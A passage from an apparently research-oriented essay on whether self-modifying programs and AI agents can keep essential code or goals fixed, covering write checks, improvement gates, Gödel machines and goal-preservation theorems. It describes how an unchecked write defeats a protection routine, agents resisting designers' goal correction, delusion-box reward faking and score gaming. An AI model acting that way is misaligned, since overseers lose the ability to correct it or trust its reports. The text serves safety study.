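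None of these projects compared the same learning program with an editable modifier and with a read-only one. Gödel Agent would be a good candidate for this comparison. If a read-only improvement module eliminated the 4% of trials that end unexpectedly, about 200 trials of each version would probably be enough to detect the difference. The same trials would show whether making the module read-only lowered the agent's final scores.

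## Can a program make part of its own code permanent from the inside?

A read-only module needs something to keep it read-only. For EDSAC's initial orders this was the wiring, and for an improvement module in Gödel Agent it would probably be the operating system. A program can also protect part of its own code by refusing changes to it, but only if every write passes through a check that is itself protected. Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim in the July 2026 paper that gave the safe procedure for replacing running code. They argue that such protection can never be unconditional, because a program that can rewrite all of itself can also rewrite the part that refuses changes, but their proof supports only the weaker claim.

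### How a program can contain its own text

A program that rewrites itself needs to know its current text. Usually it can read its own file or memory, but it can also work out the text without looking. This seems impossible at first, since a text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as one part (the part would be shorter than the whole). The trick is to store a fragment and use it twice, as in this instruction:

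*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows it ends up writing out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks.

A quine is a program that does the same thing: run without any input, it outputs its own text. Here is one in Python:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
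```

The variable c holds a template for the program. c % c fills the template with itself, turning %r into the template in quotation marks and %% into a single %. *Algebra of Self-Expression* (Moss, 2023) gives a Lisp version that applies a function to that function's own text. Moss also points out that programs can print one another in cycles of any length, or in endless chains where each program writes a successor without ever returning to an earlier version.

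A quine only prints its text. The recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s, lets a program do anything with its text that a program can do with a text at all. Let A be any program that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some data w. A might search the text for mistakes, for example, or write an improved version. According to the theorem, there is a program R that does with w whatever A would do with R's own text and w. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, gives a short proof:

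1. Write a program F that takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of this new program: "Run M on M's own text and call the result r. Then run A on r and w."
2. Run F on F's own text, and call the output R.
3. When R runs, it starts by running F on F's text. That is the same calculation that produced R, so r is the text of R. R then runs A on its own text and w.

As Fenner stresses, R does not start with its own text. It spends the first part of its run working the text out.

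### The argument that no code inside is safe

Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to construct a self-improving program with four parts:

- The kernel carries out the self-modification.
- The parameters contain the modifier and the evaluator, along with a limit T on simulated steps.
- The payload holds everything else, such as the code for the program's task and any stored data.
- The description encodes the other three parts, so that the kernel can recover the full text.

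In each round, the kernel recovers the text and simulates it for up to T steps. The evaluator judges the result, and the modifier writes the next version and a new description to match. If the description were out of date, the next round would start from the wrong text.

By their Theorem A1, such a program can turn into any source code in a finite number of rounds, and it remains a working self-improver until the last round. In the proof, a modifier that tries the possibilities one by one, with an evaluator that accepts everything, first produces a version whose payload contains the target text as data. Then a modifier that outputs the target text, whatever its input, makes that text the next program. The kernel can be replaced too, because their procedure for replacing running code also works on it.

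Corollary A1 applies this to safety. Suppose a program contains the rule "never delete a user's files". By the theorem, some sequence of changes can rewrite the region that holds the rule. The evaluator could veto those changes, but it is in the parameters, which some sequence of changes can also rewrite. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unconditional protection needs a boundary outside the program that the program cannot write to, such as hardware, a separate runtime system or an institution.

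### Where the proof swaps the modifier

The proof relies on a modifier that the program may not have. Under the paper's Definition A4, the modifier and evaluator already in a program determine its next version. If the modifier returns the current text unchanged, every later version is identical. Such a program has all four parts in the right places but never turns into any other program, so it is a counterexample to Theorem A1 as worded.

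The proof avoids this case by replacing the program's own modifier and evaluator with the one-by-one modifier and the accept-all evaluator. But that replacement is itself a rewrite of the parameters, which the program's own modifier would have to make. A program that keeps changing can also be a counterexample. If its modifier only ever adds 1 to a counter in the payload, the program goes through infinitely many versions with the same kernel, parameters and safety rule.

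Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. In a remark after the proof, they write that a stricter evaluator limits which paths the system actually takes, but not which source codes it could reach in principle. The same is true of the modifier. But the system could reach the source codes they rule out only if it had a different modifier and evaluator, which would make it a different program.

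The proof supports only the claim that no region is immune under every choice of modifier and evaluator. This is weaker than the claim that every such program can rewrite every region of itself. In the toy machine, COPY can write to any cell, so for each cell there is some program that overwrites it. But a program that consists of JUMP 0 in cell 0 never writes anything, so its one instruction is permanent even though nothing protects it.

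The theorem does hold if external input can determine the modifier's edits, and Zhang and colleagues allow such input elsewhere in the paper. If a modifier makes whatever edits a user requests, the user can turn the program into anything.

I think the weaker claim is still a serious warning for AI agents. An agent's modifier is usually a language model, and nobody can list in advance the edits it will propose. The designer should assume that it will eventually propose a change to the safety rule, so something has to refuse that change every time.

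### A check that lies inside the area it protects

Suppose that every write a program makes passes through a check, and that the check refuses any write to a protected address. Suppose also that the check itself, along with its list of protected addresses, is in the protected area. Then the protected area never changes. The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

- At the start, the protected cells hold their original contents.
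- Suppose they still do after k steps. The check is then intact. If the next step writes anything, the write passes through the check, which refuses it if the address is protected. So the protected cells still hold their original contents after k + 1 steps.

The argument assumes nothing about the modifier, which may be clever, broken or malicious.

The same idea works in the four-part program. As its last step, the modifier compares its draft with the current version. If the kernel or the parameters differ in any way, it discards the draft and returns the current text. The modifier is in the parameters, so this comparison also protects the code that performs it. A false description would give the next round a false "current version" to compare with, so the modifier should generate the description from the approved parts and never accept one from the draft.

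This can be reconciled with the conclusion that protection must come from outside the program's reach, because the check creates a region that the program's own writes cannot reach. If that region is called the environment and only the rest is called the program, the protection does come from outside. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as "the program". The designer can set that boundary in software, provided that the hardware executes the software correctly.

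Researchers use similar reasoning on real processors. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) treats a program as a set of instructions in memory, and running it may change anything, including those instructions. A proof about a piece of code therefore lists the locations the code may change and shows that every other location keeps its value. Any fact that depends only on those other locations is still true after the code runs. This is harder for a self-modifying program because new code keeps appearing. Someone has to prove the same thing about each new piece before it runs, or make it impossible for new code to write to memory without the check.

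### How one unchecked write defeats the check

A richer toy machine can compare numbers and has two registers, small stores outside the main memory, for a value and an address. Cells 0 to 29 are protected and contain a checking routine. Cells 10 to 14 test whether the address in the register is protected, and cell 15 carries out the write if it is not. The editable code, in cells 30 to 99, contains no COPY instructions. To write something, it fills the registers and jumps to cell 10.

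The editable code can still get past the check:

1. It asks the routine to write the number 18010 into cell 60. The routine does so, because cell 60 is unprotected.
2. It jumps to cell 60. As an instruction, 18010 is COPY 80 10.
3. The machine carries out the COPY directly, without the routine. Cell 80 holds 21500, or JUMP 15, so this instruction replaces the first step of the test in cell 10.

From then on, every request skips the test and goes straight to the write, so changing one cell has made all thirty writable. The induction fails at the third step because the write to that cell did not pass through the check. The editable code could even more easily fill the registers with a protected address and jump directly to cell 15.

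An interpreter in the protected area fixes both problems. It reads each editable instruction as data, checks any write the instruction would make, and then carries out the instruction itself. It keeps its own working data in unprotected cells. The machine's real pointer never leaves the protected area, so the machine never runs a COPY in cell 60 directly, and a JUMP 15 in the editable code only changes which number the interpreter reads next. The program runs slower because each editable instruction now takes several real ones.

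The interpreter also keeps control of execution, which the induction alone does not guarantee. Without the interpreter, the editable code could loop forever in cells 30 to 99 and never use the routine again. The protected cells would remain unchanged but never run, much like the intact code of a Tierra parasite after a hyper-parasite has taken over its processor.

Writes can also come from elsewhere. Tierra's mutations ignored its write protection, and if two processes share the memory that holds an address, one might change the address after the other has tested it but before the other writes. *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (2026) deals with a related problem, a program that tries to detect tampering by repeatedly calculating a checksum of its own code. The paper proves that each of the scheme's assumptions is necessary within its model. For instance, the checks must cover the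 checking code too, and no outside device may write to the protected memory. The scheme must also assume that no two changes cancel out in the checksum, and it doesn't claim to catch a change that an attacker reverses before the next check. Detecting a change afterward is therefore a weaker protection than refusing the write.

### Why no check can recognise every improvement

A check can refuse a write by its address just by comparing numbers. It would have to predict what programs do in order to accept all good changes and refuse all bad ones, and Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can do this in general. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties, such as "outputs 1 when given 0", that depend only on what a program computes and not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure that always finishes can correctly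 tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

The recursion theorem gives a quick proof, because it lets a program obtain its own text. Suppose a procedure D could always tell whether a program has the property. Let G be a program that has the property and B a program that lacks it. Let R be a program that obtains its own text and runs D on it. If D returns yes, R behaves like B, and if D returns no, R behaves like G. D is wrong about R in either case.

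Zhang and colleagues apply this to a program's expected performance in Theorem A3, the limit on evaluators mentioned earlier. They assume that expected performance depends only on what the program computes. An evaluator that always gives an answer will therefore accept some bad changes or reject some good ones.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove the same limit for direct comparisons between an old version and a new one, and give a version of the proof in the proof checker Lean. Their proof uses a candidate that runs the gate (the procedure that accepts or rejects changes) on itself. The candidate then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Since 1 is the better result, the candidate is an improvement only if the gate rejects it.

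Moser and colleagues also rule out several ways round the problem:

- A random gate that is wrong at most a third of the time would not help. An ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer, which would give a perfect gate.
- Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists.
- A search procedure has what looks like an easier job, since it only needs to return one improvement when a generator of proposals offers any. It fails too, because the generator's proposals can depend on what the search returns.

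A gate that consults a person falls outside these results, which cover only fully automatic procedures. That doesn't mean the person will be right.

The question is still decidable for some programs. Theorem A3 relies on Theorem A1 because it covers arbitrary successors that a program can reach. If a program can reach only finitely many successors, some finite table lists the right answer for each, and a procedure that looks up the answer is always correct, although it may be that nobody knows how to fill in the table. A program on any computer with a fixed memory can reach only finitely many successors, but even the toy machine has far too many possible states to check them all, so it is more practical to ask an easier question.

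### Bounded tests

It is easier to check whether a new version does better within a time limit. If there are finitely many candidates and each gets at most T steps, a gate can run them all and compare the scores. Moser and colleagues prove that this always finishes, accepts only candidates that raise the tested score, and finds one if any exist. The self-defeating candidate is harmless here because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores zero.

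But a higher tested score may come with a lower true score. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of versions that makes this happen every time. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
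| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each change makes one slow solution fast and breaks another. The gate works as designed and nothing tricks it, but it accepts all five changes, and the program ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start.

Moser and colleagues suggest retesting periodically with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. This helps only if an earlier version still exists to go back to. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the modifier adapts to the retesting schedule. It also seems sensible to distrust results that look too good. *Infinity Machine* holds a self-modification for review when its gain exceeds a set threshold.

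For some tasks, a test can check exactly what matters. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own tools and methods for proving theorems. A fixed runtime that the agents cannot edit uses Lean to check whether each proof is correct. A rewrite may make an agent worse at finding proofs, but it can't make a wrong proof count as correct. The test doesn't guarantee that the agent will do well on the next theorem.

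### Proofs about restricted changes

A gate can also require a proof with every change. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends, although the search for one may go on forever. If the proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a false improvement. The Gödel machine is the best-known design of this kind. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a new version is better may require proving that the old one would have run forever without producing the right answer, and no sound proof system can prove every true statement of that sort.

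Narrower properties are much easier to prove. For a protected area, the proof only has to show that the new code never writes there. Some safe code will have no such proof, but a designer can often make the proof easy, for example by limiting the code to addresses that are simple to calculate.

*Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker that runs inside an operating system's kernel and checks proofs about BPF programs, small programs that users can load into the kernel while it is running. Its correctness proof is also by induction. The checker starts from a formula, and each step it accepts preserves the invariant that every conclusion so far follows from that formula. A fixed checker can still leave quite a lot open to change. *Keel* keeps its rewrite rules in a data table, separate from the checking code, so developers can add a rule without proving the whole checker correct again.

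Proofs like these used to need a great deal of human work, but now need much less. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019) mentions an earlier method that treated program code as ordinary data but required people to write the invariants by hand. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about the compiled code of xv6, a small teaching operating system. Any edit to the source can change instructions and addresses throughout the compiled code, which breaks proofs everywhere. After each edit, an AI agent repaired all the broken proofs within several hours.

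That is fast enough for a program that changes its essential code once a week. It would be slow for something like Gödel Agent, whose runs could include 30 rounds of changes, although the xv6 agent also built tools to make later repairs easier. A proof also covers only the property it is about, so a change proven to leave the protected area alone can still make the rest of the program useless.

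## Would a program with goals choose to leave its essential code alone?

A check on writes works whatever the program's goal is. Another approach relies on the goal itself for protection. A program that can foresee the effects of a change should reject any change that would defeat its current goal, even when nothing prevents it from making the change.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. These include self-improvement, self-protection and protecting the system's utility function from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) explains that this lets a system weigh conflicting goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers. According to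 *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a robot that cares only about chess would resist a change that made it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

### Judging a change by the old goal or the new one

Suppose a chess program has 100 games left to play and its goal is to win as many as it can. It can leave its code alone or make one of three changes.

| Change | Games won, the current goal | Score under the goal in force afterwards |
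|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Speed up the search for good moves | 70 | 70 |
| Delete the code that chooses moves | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the goal with "every game counts as a win" | 5 | 100 |

If the program judges each change by its current goal, it speeds up its search and keeps the code that chooses moves, because it cannot win without that code. If it judges each change by the goal it would have after the change, it replaces its goal and then has no reason to play well.

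The current goal protects essential code only as long as that code is useful. The program would replace its move-choosing code with something better, and would also give the code up for a large enough reward. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent can get a larger reward than it could earn any other way, but only by making itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A program that maximises utility accepts. The chess program, whose expected total is at most 70 wins, would trade all its essential code for 71 guaranteed wins, and could do nothing about it if the offer turned out to be false.

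*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* describes exceptions in which a system might change its own goal. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and one defeated in war might accept a partly changed goal to avoid destruction.

### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems about idealised agents. At each step, such an agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses the policy, or rule for selecting actions, that it will follow at the next step. The value of a choice has the form

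Q = E[u + γV]

Here E is the expected value, u is the utility of the next step, and V is the value of everything after it. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later utility count for less. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which differ in the goal they use to calculate u and V, and in the policy they expect to follow.

| Agent | Goal that judges the future | Policy it expects to follow | Result |
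|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at the time | Either | It installs a goal that gives every outcome the top score |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it installs | It makes only changes that are harmless by its current goal |

In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent submits the command. A realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that its future self would stop trying to win.

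The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as it does now, so it would give all four rows of the chess table a value of 60. It might delete its move-choosing code because it saw no difference between the options. Everitt and colleagues also count a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer as a kind of self-modification. The trials in which Gödel Agent terminated itself look more like such accidents than like a choice to stop, since the agent was trying to improve its code.

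The proof for realistic agents is by induction. Choosing the next policy is part of choosing an action. If the agent always takes the best action by its original goal, it will never install a policy that does worse by that goal, because it could have installed a better one. The agent therefore also takes the best actions under the new policy, including when it chooses the policy after that.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only if this strictly increases its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition. Their agent can break ties in any way, so it may also modify itself when this leaves its expected utility unchanged, but not when this lowers it.

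The theorem requires a perfect optimiser that knows which of its actions would modify it, and how. It does not cover false inputs. The realistic agent will not change its utility function, but it may still tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins that never happened.

Even where the theorem applies, the agent has a motive to protect whatever goal it started with, including a mistaken one. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its goal. If its goal is supposed to develop as it learns, it has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove code that makes it explore if exploring lowers its expected utility. Locking the code can also preserve a mistake, but the designers can usually keep a way to change it.

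### Agents that can die

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers agents whose code the environment can also overwrite. An agent "dies" when a change leaves it unable to pursue its utility. The agents are based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations and could not run on any real computer.

Each agent also has a "delusion box", which lets it replace its observations with anything it likes before they reach it.

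| Agent | Source of utility | With a delusion box | When its code can change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal | Sets the reward to its maximum | Behaves like the survival agent |
| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached a goal | Fakes the observations | Finds somewhere safe to fake them, or pursues the real goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation | Makes its observations predictable | Protects its code, but the fake observations hide any danger |
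| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently | Protects its code and keeps investigating |
| Survival | Still having its original code | Probably avoids it, unless that is dangerous | Protects its code and may stop exploring |

The reinforcement-learning agent starts to use the box no later than when its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is about 67%. Once the reward is always at its maximum, the agent has nothing to gain from the outside world except continued existence.

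Ring and Orseau show that this agent matches the survival agent only in a special case. In that case, the environment can replace the agent's program with just one other, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to zero. The agent still receives information about the outside world despite the box, so it can watch for threats. It then receives full reward exactly when its code is intact, which is also when the survival agent receives utility.

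The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because using the box means replacing their observations of the world with fake ones, and they can't look out for danger while they do that. A goal-seeking agent might hide, remove threats or negotiate with whatever could harm it before using the box.

The survival agent can become too cautious. In one example, whenever the agent takes a particular action, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. After enough experience the agent never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became safe and useful.

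Only the knowledge-seeking agent works as designed, because it learns nothing from observations it made up itself. It needs its code in order to keep learning, but it gets no utility from merely keeping that code intact.

Ring and Orseau present most of these results as arguments, not formal proofs, and the agents are far from anything a programmer could build. But the reinforcement-learning case is a useful warning that an agent may protect its code very well because it has stopped doing the job the code was written for.

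### The Gödel machine

The realistic agent knows which change is best without having to prove it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite nearly all its code, but only after proving that doing so now is better than continuing to search for other rewrites.

The initial code has a part that deals with the environment, such as an ordinary learning algorithm, and a part that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code itself, the rewards, the utility function and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The search produces pairs, each consisting of a program called switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite, and an attempted proof that running it is worthwhile. The proof must end with this inequality:

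u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here s(t₁) and Env(t₁) are the states of the machine and its environment at time t₁, and u is typically the reward expected from then until the end of the machine's life. The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown". If switchbit is 1, switchprog runs. If it is 0, the machine keeps its current code and goes on searching.

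Suppose a machine that never changed would get an expected reward of 100, and a rewrite would raise that to 110, including the benefit of anything the new version might discover later. Suppose also that further searching has an even chance of finding a rewrite worth 140, and that the machine could otherwise still use the one worth 110. Waiting is then worth 125, which is more than rewriting now, so the inequality is false and a machine with true axioms can't prove it, even though the rewrite is better than never changing.

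A rewrite can replace the proof search, the axioms and even the utility function, though the new utility function must be provably better according to the old one. It can't write to storage reserved for the hardware, such as the clock, or change the fixed rules by which the hardware moves from one state to the next. (The machine could still build itself faster hardware by acting on the world, if it could prove that this was worth the time.)

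Other limits apply until the first rewrite. The programs that generate proofs can write freely only to a scratch area. They extend a proof through fixed instructions that add axioms, apply rules of inference or record what is in memory, so they cannot insert a false step. Only an instruction called check can set switchbit or start switchprog. These limits resemble a check that protects itself, except that a valid proof can remove them.

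Schmidhuber's optimality theorem has three conditions:

- the designer can state the utility function formally;
- the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction;
- the machine found the rewrite by proving the inequality.

By the theorem, starting the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the search to produce another. The proof is short because the utility of waiting already takes into account everything the search might find later.

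Consistency seems too weak a condition, since false axioms can be consistent. The axioms also need to be true. If they gave the size of a Core War memory as 8,000 cells when it was really 8,001, the machine could install the Dwarf after proving, wrongly, that it never bombs itself.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. The initial search gives longer proof-generating programs a smaller share of the time. If there are 10 possible instructions and the shortest useful program is 20 instructions long, its share is 1 in 10^20. If that program needs 1,000 steps, the search could take about 10^23 steps, or three million years at a billion steps a second. A modern language model would probably be much better at choosing which proofs to try, but no search can prove an improvement that doesn't follow from the axioms.

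Small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be simple to prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worth the brief time the rewrite takes. But a Gödel machine may delete its proof search, and with it its ability to improve, if the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible forever. Ring and Orseau add that nothing would prevent a Gödel machine from using a delusion box. EURISKO's rule H59 similarly gained its high score by falsifying the credit records.

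### Why a program cannot easily trust its equal

Schmidhuber answers the worry about destructive later changes by saying that the proof for the first rewrite must already take them into account. This is correct if the machine finds such a proof. But the new version will make its own changes based on its own proofs, so the old version may need to show that those proofs are reliable. If both versions use the same axioms, the old version has to show that its own reasoning is reliable, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits how far it can do this. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle.

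Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to prove statements about programs. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves S, then S is true" only if it also proves S itself.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* shows the consequences in a toy game. Each program answers two kinds of question: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. A program is a "winner" if it says yes to chocolate and so do all the successors it accepts, all the successors they accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a "loser". Chocolate stands for whatever behaviour the designer wants to preserve. The programs can also consult an oracle that correctly reports whether PA proves a statement, so they never run out of time.

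A program can win by refusing all successors or by accepting only exact copies of itself, but neither rule allows any improvement. Let X be a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts a successor if PA proves that the successor is a winner. If everything PA proves is true, X is a winner. Yet it rejects an exact copy of itself, for this reason:

1. Suppose PA proves that X is a winner. Let L be a simple program that always says no to chocolate.
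2. A winner accepts only winners, so PA proves "if X accepts L, then L is a winner".
3. X accepts L exactly when PA proves that L is a winner. So PA proves "if PA proves that L is a winner, then L is a winner".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that L is a winner. But PA can also prove that L is a loser, because L says no to chocolate.

This is a contradiction, so if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove that X is a winner. X must therefore reject its copy.

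A program with stronger axioms can approve a successor with weaker ones. For example, a program that uses Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the assumption that PA's proofs are correct can approve a successor that uses only PA. But each successor must then have weaker axioms than its parent. A program that starts with seven such assumptions, each covering the system below it, runs out of them after seven changes.

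Suppose X instead accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts itself, since the statement is trivial when Y is X, but it also accepts L, which outputs "no". If X accepts L, then X can be a winner only if L is one, so PA can prove that the statement about L is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the statement, so X accepts L. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that an agent may approve obviously bad changes if its way of reasoning about its successors is too powerful, and can't approve obviously good ones if that reasoning is too weak.

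A better rule for the toy game counts the steps to a loss. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that says no, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself, because PA trivially proves that X can't lose in fewer steps than X. X also wins, provided that PA's proofs are correct. X says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. Therefore no successor it accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two, and the same argument rules out a loss in any number of steps.

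The rule works because X only has to compare the successor with itself, without proving that either is safe. The Gödel machine's inequality also compares new code with old, so the obstacle may not block all of the machine's rewrites. But the game has only one kind of good behaviour, and it is much harder to compare two programs when one is better at some things and worse at others.

### How small errors can grow

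Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show what can happen when its choices are only nearly the best. Their agent may accept any option whose expected discounted utility is within ε of the maximum. If it can modify itself, the expected loss of value by step t can be as large as

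min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the most utility the agent could obtain, given that it gets at most 1 unit per step. The first comes from discounting. At step 1, a loss of δ at step t counts as a loss of only γ^(t−1) × δ, so the agent may tolerate it if this is at most ε. Tětek and colleagues prove that agents can come within a factor of γ of this limit.

Suppose γ is 0.9, which makes the maximum value 10, and ε is 0.1, or 1% of that.

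| Step | Largest possible loss, as a share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 11 | 3% |
| 21 | 8% |
| 31 | 24% |
| 41 | 68% |
| 45 | 100% |

For instance, the agent could install a policy that works perfectly for 44 steps and then does nothing useful. Measured from step 1, the loss is 0.097, which is within the tolerance. An agent that made errors of the same size but could not modify itself would stay within 1% at every step.

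An agent that cares more about the future deteriorates more slowly. With the same 1% tolerance, the limit reaches 100% at step 8 if γ is 0.5 and at step 460 if γ is 0.99. The loss would matter little to designers who also cared less about later steps, but it matters to designers who want good long-term performance and used discounting only because planning far ahead is difficult.

Tětek and colleagues found that errors of knowledge do not compound in this way. They considered perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment or a discount factor that is too low. Such an agent makes the best choices according to its flawed knowledge, so it has no reason to switch to a policy that is worse by the same standard. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an error of up to 0.01 in each step's utility loses at most 2% of the maximum value, and an error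 of 0.01 in its beliefs loses at most about 17%, however long the agent runs.

So a perfect planner with a slightly wrong goal may be safer to leave in charge of its own code than an imperfect planner with the right goal. Real programs, certainly including language-model agents, are imperfect planners. But these are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues stress that a given agent may do better. The researchers also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody outside can correct it.

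Outside correction could help a great deal. If people restored the initial policy every ten steps, the loss in the example would presumably stay below 3%, as long as that policy still suited the situation. People would need an intact copy of the initial policy, and the agent would have to let them use it. An agent that protects its current goal might try to stop them if its goal had changed in the meantime.

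### Settling for less than proof

One reply to the Löbian obstacle is that a program doesn't need certainty about its successor. Schmidhuber describes a version of the Gödel machine for unreliable hardware, in which theorems are true only with some probability. He notes that this avoids some consistency problems, since a prediction that was only 99% likely can fail without contradicting anything. Similarly, a program might accept a successor it considers very likely to reason well.

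The program would still have to estimate that probability, and if its reasoning is faulty, it may misjudge its own reliability. Small risks of an unsound successor also add up, just as small risks of a fatal rewrite do, so the program would have to become justifiably more confident with each change.

Another reply is to test changes instead of proving anything about them. Zhang and colleagues report that practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical estimates and tests. A system called STOP scores changes to its code by the result's performance on outside benchmarks. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates the long-term promise of whole lineages of agents, so it may favour a change that helps only after several more. A test with a time limit avoids the Löbian obstacle because it does not have to establish anything about all later versions. For the same reason,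 it can miss a delayed failure, as a 44-step test would with the policy that stops being useful at step 45.

A program can also watch the results of a change after making it. In earlier work, Schmidhuber and colleagues did this with the "success-story algorithm", which undoes self-modifications unless the learner has been earning reward faster since it made them. This requires no foresight, and learners that used it solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe. However, the learner's own editable policy helps determine when the algorithm runs, so a bad change could postpone the check that would have undone it. The algorithm also cannot undo a change that stops the program.

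## Which code is kept fixed in practice, and how well does that work?

A designer who doesn't trust a program's goals to protect its essential code can keep part of the system fixed instead. The main choices of what to keep fixed address different failures.

| Fixed part | What it helps against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The starter, which loads a fresh copy | A program that stops or wrecks its code | The fresh copy may make the same mistake again |
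| The rule about which writes to allow | Damage to protected code | Bad changes to the rest |
| The evaluator | False claims of success | Harm that the tests do not measure |
| The record of past versions | Changes that turn out badly | Faults that nobody notices |
| The goals | Gradual drift from the designer's purpose | A new interpretation of the same goals |

EDSAC's initial orders were a fixed starter. The systems of 2026 tend to combine several of these parts.

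The protection also depends on what keeps the code fixed. A separate process can block a write whatever the program tries, while an instruction such as "do not edit this file" works only if the model follows it. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that the search for improvements can change a safeguard if it is inside the editable part. Lenat gave EURISKO a protected layer for much the same reason.

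### Undoing changes that do not pay off

The success-story algorithm fixes the record of past versions and the rule for returning to them. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe it for a learner that collects reward over a single life, in which the clock never restarts. Just before the learner changes its policy, the algorithm saves the old values of the affected parts on a stack, a list in which the newest entry comes off first. The stack also holds markers, each with a time and the total reward up to then. An evaluation goes like this:

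1. The algorithm calculates the average reward per step since the latest marker, and also since the marker before it (or since the start, if there is only one).
2. If the average since the latest marker is higher, the algorithm keeps all the changes, adds a marker for the present and stops.
3. Otherwise, it restores the values saved since the latest marker, removes that marker and goes back to step 1.

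If there are no markers left, it adds one and stops.

Suppose a learner makes change A at step 100 and change B at step 200, with an evaluation just before each change and another at step 300.

| Steps | Changes in force | Reward earned | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | None | 10 | 10 |
| 101 to 200 | A | 20 | 30 |
| 201 to 300 | A and B | 15 | 45 |

At step 200, the average since step 100 is 0.2, above the 0.15 since the start, so the algorithm keeps A. At step 300, the average since step 200 is 0.15, below the 0.175 since step 100, so the algorithm undoes B. It then keeps A, because the 0.175 since step 100 is above the 0.15 since the start.

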